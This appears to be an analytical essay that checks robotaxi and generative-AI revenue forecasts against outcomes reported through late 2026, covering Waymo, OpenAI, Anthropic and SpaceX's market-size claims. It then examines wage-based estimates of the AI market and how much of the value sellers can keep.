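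About half of Morgan Stanley's 2018 valuation of Waymo was for trucking and deliveries, and about $80 billion was for ride-hailing. Waymo put its trucking work on hold in 2023, so its $126 billion valuation in 2026 is mostly for ride-hailing. That exceeds Morgan Stanley's 2018 figure for the ride-hailing business, even after inflation. The analysts seem to have been too optimistic about trucks and dates but not about robotaxis as a business, although the 2026 valuation is also an opinion about the future.

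More recent forecasts are much smaller. In 2025 analysts at Goldman Sachs expected American robotaxis to earn about $7 billion in 2030 with about 35,000 vehicles, or $200,000 per vehicle. The number of vehicles may prove too low, since Waymo plans to have more than half that many by 2027. The revenue per vehicle looks high, since Waymo's cars now take in roughly $116,000 a year each at $20 a ride. Even if robotaxis in the rest of the world earned three times as much in total as the American ones in 2030, worldwide revenue would be $28 billion, which would have to grow by 95% a year to reach $800 billion by 2035.

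### Why driverless cars have spread slowly

If a driving problem comes up once in a million miles, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 77 years. Waymo's fleet, which drives 6 million miles a week, would meet it six times a week, and a fleet of 20,000 cars would meet it 27 times a week. A small fleet can therefore drive well for years before its owner learns of a problem that a large fleet would face every week.

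Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 11 incidents, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The company had already recalled thousands of cars over the same fault, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Before it filed the recall, Waymo used a software update to fix a second fault, in which cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. It has no fix yet for closed lanes, so it has taken its driverless service off freeways. In February, after Waymo cars had driven improperly near stopped school buses in Austin, Mawakana said a software release had addressed the cases but was not a total fix because each situation involving a bus is different.

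Waymo reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a fleet drives N miles without a death, one can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below 3 ÷ N, so it would need 250 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers on this measure. Waymo now drives that far in about 42 weeks. A fleet of 100 cars with the same mileage per car would need 36 years, which helps explain why evidence accumulated slowly until recently.

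Regulators do not judge self-driving cars by their average record alone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", although nobody had been hurt. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second halt in the state in 2026. The first lasted more than two months.

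Uber could open in a new city as soon as it had signed up drivers, but Waymo first has to map the streets, test its cars and get any permission the law requires. Mawakana said this can take as little as a few months, but takes much longer where there are no rules for robotaxis. New York City has let Waymo test cars with a person at the wheel, but has no rules for a driverless service.

In California, Waymo needs one agency's permission to drive without a person at the wheel and another's to carry paying passengers. The second agency approved service across 18 counties in August, but Waymo said it would expand there gradually. By late October it operated in 15 American metropolitan areas, up from six in February. In one week in October, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five of its markets (Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).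 Because service starts at different times in different cities, the adoption curve is flatter for the whole country than for any one city.

Uber's drivers supply their own cars, whereas Waymo has to pay for its fleet. At Waymo's current revenue per car, it would take about 7 million vehicles to bring in $800 billion from robotaxis alone. If each cost $100,000 with its sensors, the fleet would cost $700 billion. Waymo borrowed for the first time in October 2026. The $5 billion loan carries a high interest rate, 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to Dina (2026), in *'Complement our equity financing with debt'*. That margin alone adds about $260 million a year in interest.

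The cars also drive many of their miles empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo therefore drives 1.9 miles for each mile it can charge for. If a mile cost 40 cents to drive, each paid mile would cost 77 cents, well above the 48 cents a mile implied by Uber's estimate of all the world's travel.

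Remote staff helped the California cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides. The rate per mile did not change from the second quarter, so this work grows with the fleet. Even if each case took five minutes, the total would be about 13,500 hours, which is small next to the roughly 2.2 million hours the cars drove, assuming an average of 15 miles an hour. Staff must be available whenever a car needs them, which raises the cost, and other workers clean, charge and retrieve the cars. But the vehicles and the miles driven without passengers look like larger obstacles than the remote staff.

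### Errors of timing and errors of size

A forecast can be right about how large a market will become but wrong about when. If driverless services followed Intel's path of 15% growth a year after 2035, but five years late, the 2050 forecast would be twice the actual figure, and the market would reach $7 trillion in 2055. The forecast would be just as far off in 2050 if everything happened on time but fares were half of what Strategy Analytics assumed. The 2050 total would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require data on vehicles, rides and fares.

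For an investor, a delay can be as costly as a smaller market. At a 12% discount rate, waiting five extra years for the same profits reduces their present value by 43%. A company may also give up before the market develops, as GM did.

The failed forecasts so far seem to have been wrong mainly about timing. Lyft, GM and Musk promised robotaxis years too early, but robotaxis now carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week. In California, however, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in September, a record but only 8% more than in April, while its fleet and its empty miles grew much faster. This could mean that Waymo is running out of customers at its present prices, which would suggest that the market may be smaller than forecast. But freeways were closed to its cars for part of the summer, and some of the empty cars may have been preparing new areas for service. Hubbard lists both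 explanations and notes that the data are not enough to tell which is right.

Price will probably determine the market's final size. A $20 fare for the average California ride of 4.25 miles is about $4.70 a mile, ten times what the average mile of travel costs now. At that price robotaxis compete with taxis and Uber, and few families would sell their cars. For robotaxis to replace car ownership on the scale Intel imagined, fares would have to fall a long way, and the number of rides would have to grow by a larger factor than fares fell.

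### Why the large forecast could still be right

Strategy Analytics did not expect driverless vehicles to spread worldwide until 2035, so the robotaxis operating in 15 American cities in 2026 are, if anything, early. Lanctot wrote that regulation would take generations to change and that drivers' trust would take decades to build. The difficulties of 2026 are the kind he expected, so they are poor evidence against his figure for 2050.

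Uber's history also supports the forecast, because its rides far outgrew an estimate based on what people had spent on taxis. A driverless car could lower the price further, run all night, and carry people who cannot drive. One of Lanctot's imagined customers is an 85-year-old whose car rearranges its seats to fit his wheelchair. Competition from Tesla and the Chinese companies should lower both vehicle prices and fares, and demand for rides seems to rise sharply when fares fall.

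Trucking is the weakest part of the case. The American company Aurora started driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, but the business is very small. Trucks also spend most of their time on freeways, where Waymo's cars have an unsolved problem. Long-haul trucking accounts for 38% of Intel's total. If the passenger forecast came true in full but driverless trucks never spread, revenue in 2050 would be about $4.3 trillion.

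## Revenue forecasts for generative AI since 2023

Forecasters of generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code, chose much nearer dates than Intel did, so some of their forecasts can already be checked. Most of those were too low. The best-known one that was too high was based on office workers paying a monthly fee. Much of the growth has instead come from companies that pay according to how much they use, especially for writing software.

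### Two industry forecasts from June 2023

On 1 June 2023 analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the market would grow by 42% a year, from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion in 2032, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT to Fuel $1.3 Trillion AI Market by 2032, BI Report Says* (2023). By then generative AI would take 12% of all spending on information technology, up from under 1%, according to *Generative AI Revenue Will Reach $1.3T in 2032*. The analysts therefore had a total of nearly $11 trillion in mind:

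$10.8 trillion × 12% ≈ $1.3 trillion

Their market included much more than what people pay to use AI. Of the $40 billion in 2022, 85% was for computing equipment to train models, 10% was for running them, and 5%, or $2 billion, was for software and services. Adding software sales to the computing behind them counts some money twice. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion from customers and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), so such a total would include that $5.6 billion twice.

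The analysts expected $67 billion for 2023, according to WN Hub's *Analysts*. If the market grew at a steady rate from there to $1.3 trillion, it would reach about $180 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone will probably have about $90 billion of revenue this year, and neither sells the training equipment that made up most of the market in 2022. OpenAI has also committed to spending $1.4 trillion on data centres over eight years, according to The Shift's *OpenAI's $1.4T Bet on Compute*. That averages $175 billion a year, close to the $180 billion for the whole market, but the commitment doesn't show how much OpenAI spent in 2026.

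The forecast has therefore been too low so far, and Bloomberg Intelligence has raised it twice. In 2025 it forecast $1.8 trillion for 2032, and it now forecasts $2.3 trillion, or 22% of technology spending, according to Structured Retail Products. These figures imply total technology spending of about $10.5 trillion in 2032, almost the same as the 2023 forecast implied. The forecast rose because the analysts nearly doubled the share they expect AI to take.

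A week after the first Bloomberg forecast, S&P Global published one that looked far more cautious. Its *Generative AI Software Market Forecast to Expand Near 10 Times by 2028* (2023) put the combined 2023 revenue of 263 software companies that sold generative AI products at $3.7 billion and forecast $36 billion for 2028. The two forecasts' starting points are closer than they seem, because software in Bloomberg's market came to about $3.4 billion in 2023 if its share was still 5%.

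S&P's forecast of 58% annual growth implies a market of about $15 billion in 2026. Anthropic had more revenue than that in the third quarter alone. Including October at its reported rate of sales, Anthropic has taken in about $40 billion this year, so it alone passed S&P's 2028 figure for the whole market more than two years early. S&P had counted vendors and their sales, the method that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce considers more accurate. But in June 2023 those vendors had been selling these products for only a few months, and their sales were a poor guide to what customers would buy once the models improved.

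### A third of Office subscribers at $100 a month

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the large technology companies would each invest many hundreds of billions of dollars in AI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024), and he needed to show that revenue on a similar scale was possible.

He started with a trend. OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If AI revenue kept doubling at that speed, he wrote, it would reach about $10 billion in early 2025, and a company such as Google or Microsoft might reach $100 billion in the middle of 2026. To make the second figure easier to believe, he asked whether a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on:

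350 million × ⅓ × $100 × 12 = $140 billion a year

An average worker, he argued, would need to save only a few hours a month for the fee to be worthwhile.

Microsoft already sold such an add-on, Microsoft 365 Copilot, at a list price of $30 a month. In January 2026 it told investors that it had 15 million paid Copilot seats and about 450 million paid commercial subscriptions to its Office software.

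| | Aschenbrenner's example | Microsoft in January 2026 | Example ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid Office subscriptions | 350 million | 450 million | 0.78 |
| Share paying for the assistant | 33% | 3.3% | 10 |
| Price per month | $100 | $30 | 3.3 |
| Yearly revenue | $140 billion | $5.4 billion | 26 |

The number of subscribers was the most reliable assumption in the calculation, and it was slightly low. The share of subscribers who paid was ten times too high, and the price was more than three times too high. The table understates the combined effect of these two errors, because 3% of subscribers bought the assistant at $30 and fewer would have bought it at $100. Even if all 450 million subscribers had paid the list price, Microsoft would have earned $162 billion a year, only slightly more than Aschenbrenner expected from a third of them.

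The comparison is a few months early, since Aschenbrenner was writing about mid-2026 and Microsoft has probably sold more seats since January. Even with three times as many seats, his example would be almost nine times too high. Large customers also negotiate discounts, which would make the true revenue lower. But Aschenbrenner offered the calculation to illustrate how $100 billion might come about, and he gave no date by which Office users in particular would be paying.

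Anthropic told American regulators that employers pay on average less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That average covers only companies that have already decided to buy the plan.

His extrapolation of the trend did much better than the Office example. OpenAI announced annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, a few months later than he projected. Doubling every six months from $2 billion in February 2024 gives $81 billion at the end of October 2026, exactly what Anthropic reported for that date. No single AI developer reached $100 billion on time, since Anthropic was at $47 billion in late May, but one may reach it only months late.

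### OpenAI's projections

OpenAI is a private company, and its forecasts have become public mostly through press reports about documents it showed to investors. The New York Times reported one set in September 2024, and Bloomberg and The Information reported later sets. The figures below are for calendar-year revenue.

| Reported in | For 2025 | For 2026 | For 2029 | For 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
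| September 2024 | $11.6 billion | | $100 billion | |
| Spring 2025 | $12.7 billion | $29.4 billion | $125 billion | $174 billion |
| February 2026 | | | | over $280 billion |

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, so the forecast made in 2024 was 11% too low. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, but annualised revenue passed $20 billion around the end of 2025, reached about $50 billion by the end of September 2026 and has stayed there since. This suggests 2026 revenue of $30 billion to $40 billion, so the spring 2025 forecast for that year was about right or somewhat low.

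OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was about 20% below its most recent internal target, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, so the target must have been a little over $60 billion. The company had exceeded forecasts made a year or two ahead, but it missed this one, made only a few months ahead. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders blame the halt in growth on customers who have not increased their spending. Extrapolating the summer's growth would have repeated the mistake that makers of colour televisions made in the 1960s.

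From about $35 billion in 2026, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 42% a year to reach the $100 billion forecast for 2029, and by 68% a year to reach the $280 billion forecast for 2030. OpenAI made the 2030 forecast after it had seen how 2025 turned out. It is not yet known whether either forecast will be met.

Consumer revenue depends on how many people use a product, what share of them subscribe and how much they pay. In September 2024 ChatGPT had roughly 250 million weekly users and about 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month. By February 2026 it had more than 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users.

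- The number of users rose 3.6-fold.
- The share who paid rose from about 4% to 5.6%, or 1.4-fold.
- The price of the standard plan did not change.

According to the 2024 documents, OpenAI planned to raise the subscription price to $22 by the end of that year and to $44 within five years. Instead it kept the standard price at $20 and in January 2026 started selling an $8 plan in the United States. It reached its revenue forecast with more customers and a lower price than planned, and it now hopes to earn money from the other 94% of users through advertising. The company told Fortune that advertising was "scaling rapidly" but gave no figure.

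### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its revenue is better documented than OpenAI's. Its unaudited revenue rose from $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026).

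Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, but sales were still growing, and a month later the company reported a run rate of $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The run rate had been $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to InterCapital.

Anthropic's own forecasts were too low. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion to $26 billion at the end of 2026. Its run rate passed three times the upper figure two months before that date. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in revenue within a year was perhaps "the most likely world". Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) called the remark prophetic. Forecasts over shorter periods were closer. For the second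 quarter of 2026 the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the actual figure was $11.6 billion.

But Anthropic's growth is slowing. Its run rate rose by about 39% a month between the end of 2025 and late May 2026, and by about 11% a month from then until October. Quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company warned investors in its filing that growth might slow further, according to Ehsan. Some of the revenue may also prove temporary. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue, or about $2 billion over nine months, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

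### Comparing the two companies

Mills explained that the gap between the $70 billion and the $50 billion reported for OpenAI comes from certain partner sales, which OpenAI records net (its own share only) and Anthropic would record gross (the full price). The choice matters a great deal for Anthropic because nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

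On the gross method, Anthropic's $81 billion is 16% more than OpenAI's $70 billion. Converting Anthropic's figure to the net method requires a guess at what the cloud companies keep. If they kept 20%, Anthropic's figure would fall by $8 billion to $73 billion, which is 46% more than OpenAI's $50 billion.

Which company leads depends on the accounting method because the companies' agreements with their partners differ. OpenAI's revenue rises by 40% when it counts partner sales in full, so it must keep a small part of them. If it kept a fifth, for example, it would record $5 billion of $25 billion in partner sales. Gross figures show how much customers spend on each company's models, and net figures are closer to what each company has left to pay for its own computing and staff.

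Market forecasts are about what customers pay, so gross figures are the right ones to check them against. The two companies' customers were spending about $150 billion a year in the autumn of 2026. Adding the commonly quoted figures of $81 billion and $50 billion gives a total about $20 billion too low, because it mixes the two methods.

OpenAI's run rate has a further uncertainty. Landymore writes that the company projects a year's revenue from metered use, based on recent data, and adds it to revenue from active subscriptions. Such a projection will be too high if customers have just finished an unusually large piece of work. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation.

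### Where the money came from

Most early calculations, including the Office example, multiplied a number of people by a monthly fee, which limits what each person can spend. A company that pays by the amount of text its programs send and receive has no such limit, and software agents that write and test code for hours can use a great deal of text.

Anthropic's customers show how much this matters. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. That measure compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier. If it applies to the third quarter, the customers of 2025 increased their spending from $1.4 billion to about $12.4 billion, and new customers added the remaining $4.5 billion:

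growth in revenue = 9.0 (spending per existing customer) × 1.36 (new customers) ≈ 12.3

Most of the growth therefore came from higher use per customer, the factor forecasters were most likely to leave out. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the same period, perhaps mostly because existing customers began to spend more.

Spending is also concentrated. The five largest customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion. At Aschenbrenner's $100 a month, 9 million office workers would have paid about as much over the same months.

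Businesses account for about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, by InterCapital's estimate, while OpenAI's comes mostly from consumers. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes the jump in 2026 mainly to large companies and to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers, Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models and 54% of the spending on coding, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, ran the survey, but Anthropic's later revenue makes the result easy to believe.

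OpenAI is moving in the same direction. It said its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Its total annualised revenue then stopped growing, so either business sales also stalled in October and November or consumer revenue fell. The company has not published figures that would show which happened.

### How far prices fell

AI developers charge for metered use by the token, a unit of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The price of output of a given quality has fallen rapidly. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the system behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. A million tokens from such a model cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of about 280-fold. Epoch AI, a research group, did the same for several tests in 2025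 and found that prices had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

After a 280-fold price cut, a seller's revenue stays the same only if its customers use 280 times as much. Google said that its systems processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024 and 480 trillion a year later, about 50 times as many. If prices had also fallen 50-fold for everything Google's customers bought, revenue would have stayed flat, an elasticity of about 1. But a large part of this use is free, such as the summaries above Google's search results, so the comparison is weak evidence of how paying customers behave.

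Revenue rose because customers moved to better models. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for every version of Claude Sonnet, its mid-sized model, that it released in 2024 and 2025, even as the model improved. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. The steep fall in prices has therefore applied mostly to models that the best-paying customers had already stopped using.

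Anthropic's filing gives a rare measurement of how much revenue a seller loses by cutting prices. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Revenue would otherwise have been $17.6 billion, so the average price fell by about 3.4%. Measured at the old prices, use grew by 52%.

Dividing 52 by 3.4 gives an elasticity of about 15, which is implausibly high because it would mean that a 10% price cut more than doubled sales. Nearly all of the growth must have had other causes, such as better models and new kinds of work for them, and a single quarter's figures can't separate the effect of price from the rest. The price cuts were small compared with the growth in demand, since a 3.5% increase in usage would have offset them.

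The next cut may be larger. Anthropic told regulators that its Opus 5.5 model reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that moved all its work to the new model would have to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from it as before. Whether customers do so depends on how much useful work they had been holding back because of cost. OpenAI's customers were spending the same amount in October and November as two months earlier, which is a warning. They may have been getting more work done for the money, or they may have preferred a competitor.

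### Cheaper models with downloadable weights

Customers can also switch to a cheaper supplier. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so any company with suitable computers can run the models without paying the developer. Cloud companies compete to run these open-weight models for others, which pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

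If 30% of the text that companies now buy from the leading developers moved to open-weight models at a tenth of the price, total spending would fall by 27%, even though companies used as much AI as before. A forecaster who predicted use correctly but missed this move would overestimate the market. The remaining spending on that 30% would go to whoever owns the computers that run the open-weight models.

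American companies have been making this change. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called fast and cheap. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a widely used programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Cursor matters more to this market than its size suggests, because it also sells its users access to the leading developers' models. When a company like that replaces a supplier, its customers may hardly notice, and the supplier loses the revenue all at once. Anthropic's five largest customers spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, so losing one would cost the company about 5% of its sales.

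Estimates of how widely open-weight models are used vary. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models, they handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. In the Menlo Ventures survey of large companies, their share was 11%, down from 19% a year earlier. OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, and Menlo has invested in a company that sells closed models, so the share across the whole market in 2025 was probably between the two figures. Neither figure covers 2026. Open-weight models also account for a smaller share of spending than of use because they are much cheaper.

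Competition has increased since then. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in the first days of December 2026, and Forlini reports that Google's inexpensive Neon model has been gaining market share on OpenRouter since November. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have led to the discounts that cost Anthropic $600 million.

Open-weight models have so far done little visible damage to Anthropic's revenue, which grew by 47% in the third quarter while they were freely available. They tend to match the quality that the leading developers sold some months earlier, and by then a developer that earns four-fifths of its revenue from models under six months old has already moved most of its customers to newer ones. But relying on new models also leaves such a developer exposed. If one disappoints, customers have little reason to keep paying a premium for the old one, and cheaper models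 catch up with it within months. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn when early users were unimpressed by GPT-6.2.

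## Sizing the AI market by the world's wages

Aschenbrenner's Office example multiplied the number of office workers by a monthly fee. Some newer estimates start from what employers pay for the work that AI might do. These estimates are many times larger because companies spend far more on wages than on software. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year.

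Start-ups and their investors used the method before the large AI developers did. In 2024 Foundation Capital, a venture-capital firm, estimated a market of $4.6 trillion by adding the salaries in certain office jobs to what companies spend on outsourced services. When Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all paid work, launched in April 2025, it put its potential market at everything the world's workers earn. That is the source of the $60 trillion figure, which is plausible because it is about half of world GDP. But it would be the right market size only for a company that could do every job and charge the full wage for it.

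### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to go public. A draft of its prospectus put its total addressable market at as much as $28.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026). The public version in May gave the same figure, which excludes China and Russia but is still almost as large as the GDP of the United States. The Stanford economist Ryan Cummings called the estimate "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026).

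Fortune (2026) listed the parts of the total. In *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, the analysts' newsletter Cape Fear Advisors worked out how SpaceX could have arrived at each part.

| Part of the market | SpaceX's figure | Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | A research firm's estimates for launches, satellites and related services |
| Satellite broadband | $870 billion | 1.75 billion households at $42 a month |
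| Satellite service for mobile phones | $740 billion | 6.5 billion devices at $9.50 a month |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | The world's AI chips in 2030, rented at $3.33 an hour |
| AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 5.5 billion people at about $11.75 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | World spending on online advertising in 2025 |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | The size of the world's digital economy |

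Cape Fear Advisors chose the monthly prices itself, so the close matches show only that SpaceX could have used such prices. The reconstruction of AI infrastructure, at $2.95 trillion, is the least exact. It depends on a rental price that fell from about $8 an hour in early 2023 to $3.33 by late 2025. If the price fell to $1.75 by 2030, the market would be about half as large.

Enterprise applications make up $22.7 trillion, or 80%, of the total. Cape Fear Advisors traces this figure to a report on the digital economy by the Digital Cooperation Organization, which Saudi Arabia and five other countries founded in 2020. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the report among its sources. The figure therefore does not appear to be a sum of wages, although SpaceX is developing a system called Macrohard with Tesla that is supposed to do people's computer work,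 from coding to management. Wang and Seetharaman of Reuters quote the company's plan to serve "the digital needs of the world's largest industries".

The organisation's estimate covers all economic activity that relies on digital technology, including online shopping, streaming, payments and telecommunications. An AI supplier could never collect most of that money. When someone buys a $100 coat online, most of the $100 goes to the companies that made, sold and delivered the coat. SpaceX also seems to have counted some money twice, because its total lists telecommunications and online advertising separately, though both are already part of the digital economy.

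The organisation's $22.7 trillion is for the whole world, but SpaceX said it had excluded China and Russia. It seems more likely that SpaceX forgot to subtract them from its largest item than that it calculated the number in some other way and the match is a coincidence.

SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, about 0.01% of the company's $26.5 trillion estimate of its AI market. SpaceX warned investors not to rely unduly on its market-size estimates.

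### Anthropic's reported $30 trillion

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion. According to the Journal's sources, the company had looked at all the work that AI models could complete. Explaining the reasoning in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026), the venture capitalist Alex Brunicki said that when Claude writes code it arguably replaces a person's work from start to finish, so its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Earlier business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them outright.

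As of August, Anthropic had not published the $30 trillion figure, and the sources said it could still change. According to the research firm Sacra, the company publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The August reports predate both documents and can't confirm that either includes the figure, so quoting it as Anthropic's official estimate would require finding it in one of them first.

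Anthropic's reported revenue projection for 2028 is much smaller, at $190 billion to $200 billion. That is under 1% of $30 trillion.

### The arithmetic

A wage-based estimate multiplies three factors:

yearly revenue = pay for all work × share of the work AI can do × share of the former pay that sellers can charge

Anthropic's reported figure is half of the world's $60 trillion of pay, so the share of work AI can do multiplied by its price as a share of current pay must equal 50%. The company could have assumed that AI can do half of all paid work for what people are paid now, or all of it for half as much. The reported description mentions only the work that AI could complete, which fits the first assumption better.

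The third factor is the hardest to justify. An invented example shows how much depends on it, using these assumptions:

- Employers pay $60 trillion a year for all work.
- AI can do 30% of that work, measured by pay, which makes $18 trillion.
- The computing for a task costs 2.5% of what a person was paid to do it.
- Customers buy the same amount of work as before.

| Price of AI work, as a share of the former pay | Sellers' revenue | Customers' saving |
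|---|---|---|
| 100% | $18 trillion | none |
| 50% | $9 trillion | $9 trillion |
| 20% | $3.6 trillion | $14.4 trillion |
| 5% (twice the computing cost) | $0.9 trillion | $17.1 trillion |
| 2.5% (the computing cost alone) | $0.45 trillion | $17.55 trillion |

AI does the same work in every row. That work is worth $18 trillion to customers, judging by what they used to pay for it, but the sellers' revenue ranges from all of that to a fortieth of it. A prediction that AI will do trillions of dollars' worth of work is therefore about value to users, and it implies little about revenue without an assumption about price.

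A seller without competitors could charge a little less than the wage, but competition moves the price towards the cost of computing. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about twice what it spent on computing. If that ratio held in the example, the price would be 5% of the former pay and the market would be worth $0.9 trillion.

Wages would also fall. If AI could do a job for a twentieth of the usual pay, few employers would keep paying people the old rate for it. The $60 trillion is the value of work at today's wages, so that total would shrink as AI took over the work.

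### How much of the value sellers keep

The best-known evidence on the third factor comes from the economist William Nordhaus (2004). *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* estimates how much of the benefit of new technology goes to the companies that introduce it. Faster productivity growth would raise profits above the normal return on capital if companies kept the gains, and would lower prices if customers received them. Nordhaus based his estimate on productivity and profit data for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

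His answer was 2.2%. Companies kept about 7% of the gain at first, and he judged that this share shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up. With a constant discount rate, the share kept over the whole life of an innovation is:

share kept = initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + yearly shrinkage)

At a discount rate of 9%, which I chose because it reproduces his result, this is 7% × 0.09 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 2.2%.

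The 2.2% is sellers' extra profit as a share of the gain. Their revenue would be higher because it also has to cover their costs. In the example, AI uses $0.45 trillion of computing to do work that used to earn $18 trillion in pay, a gain of $17.55 trillion. If sellers kept 2.2% of that gain as extra profit, their revenue would be about $0.8 trillion, plus whatever covers their other costs and normal profit. At the initial 7%, revenue on the same basis would be about $1.7 trillion, or 9% of the former pay.

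Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over half a century and the whole economy, and some companies have kept far more. His data also end before most of today's large software companies grew up. AI developers may keep more than 2.2% if they replace their products often, which could keep them near the initial share. Anthropic, for example, earns over 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old. But even the initial share is a small fraction of what an estimate assumes when it counts workers' full wages.

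### The case for the wage-based estimate

People buy more of something when it becomes cheaper, and much work is never done because it costs too much. Small companies go without software they would like, and most families can't afford a private tutor. Today's wage bill leaves out this work, just as Damodaran's taxi market left out the people who would ride only when cars became cheap and easy to find. Uber's ride bookings reached more than four times his forecast. Similarly, Amazon's sales have long since passed the $90 billion world book market described in its 1997 prospectus.

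In the example, if AI work is priced at 5% of the former pay and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy about 4.5 times as much work as before, and revenue is $4 trillion instead of $0.9 trillion. With an elasticity of 1, they buy 20 times as much and revenue stays at $18 trillion. At today's wages, that much work would be worth six times all the work that people now do for pay. That is an enormous amount, but computers can do work that no employer would ever have hired a person for.

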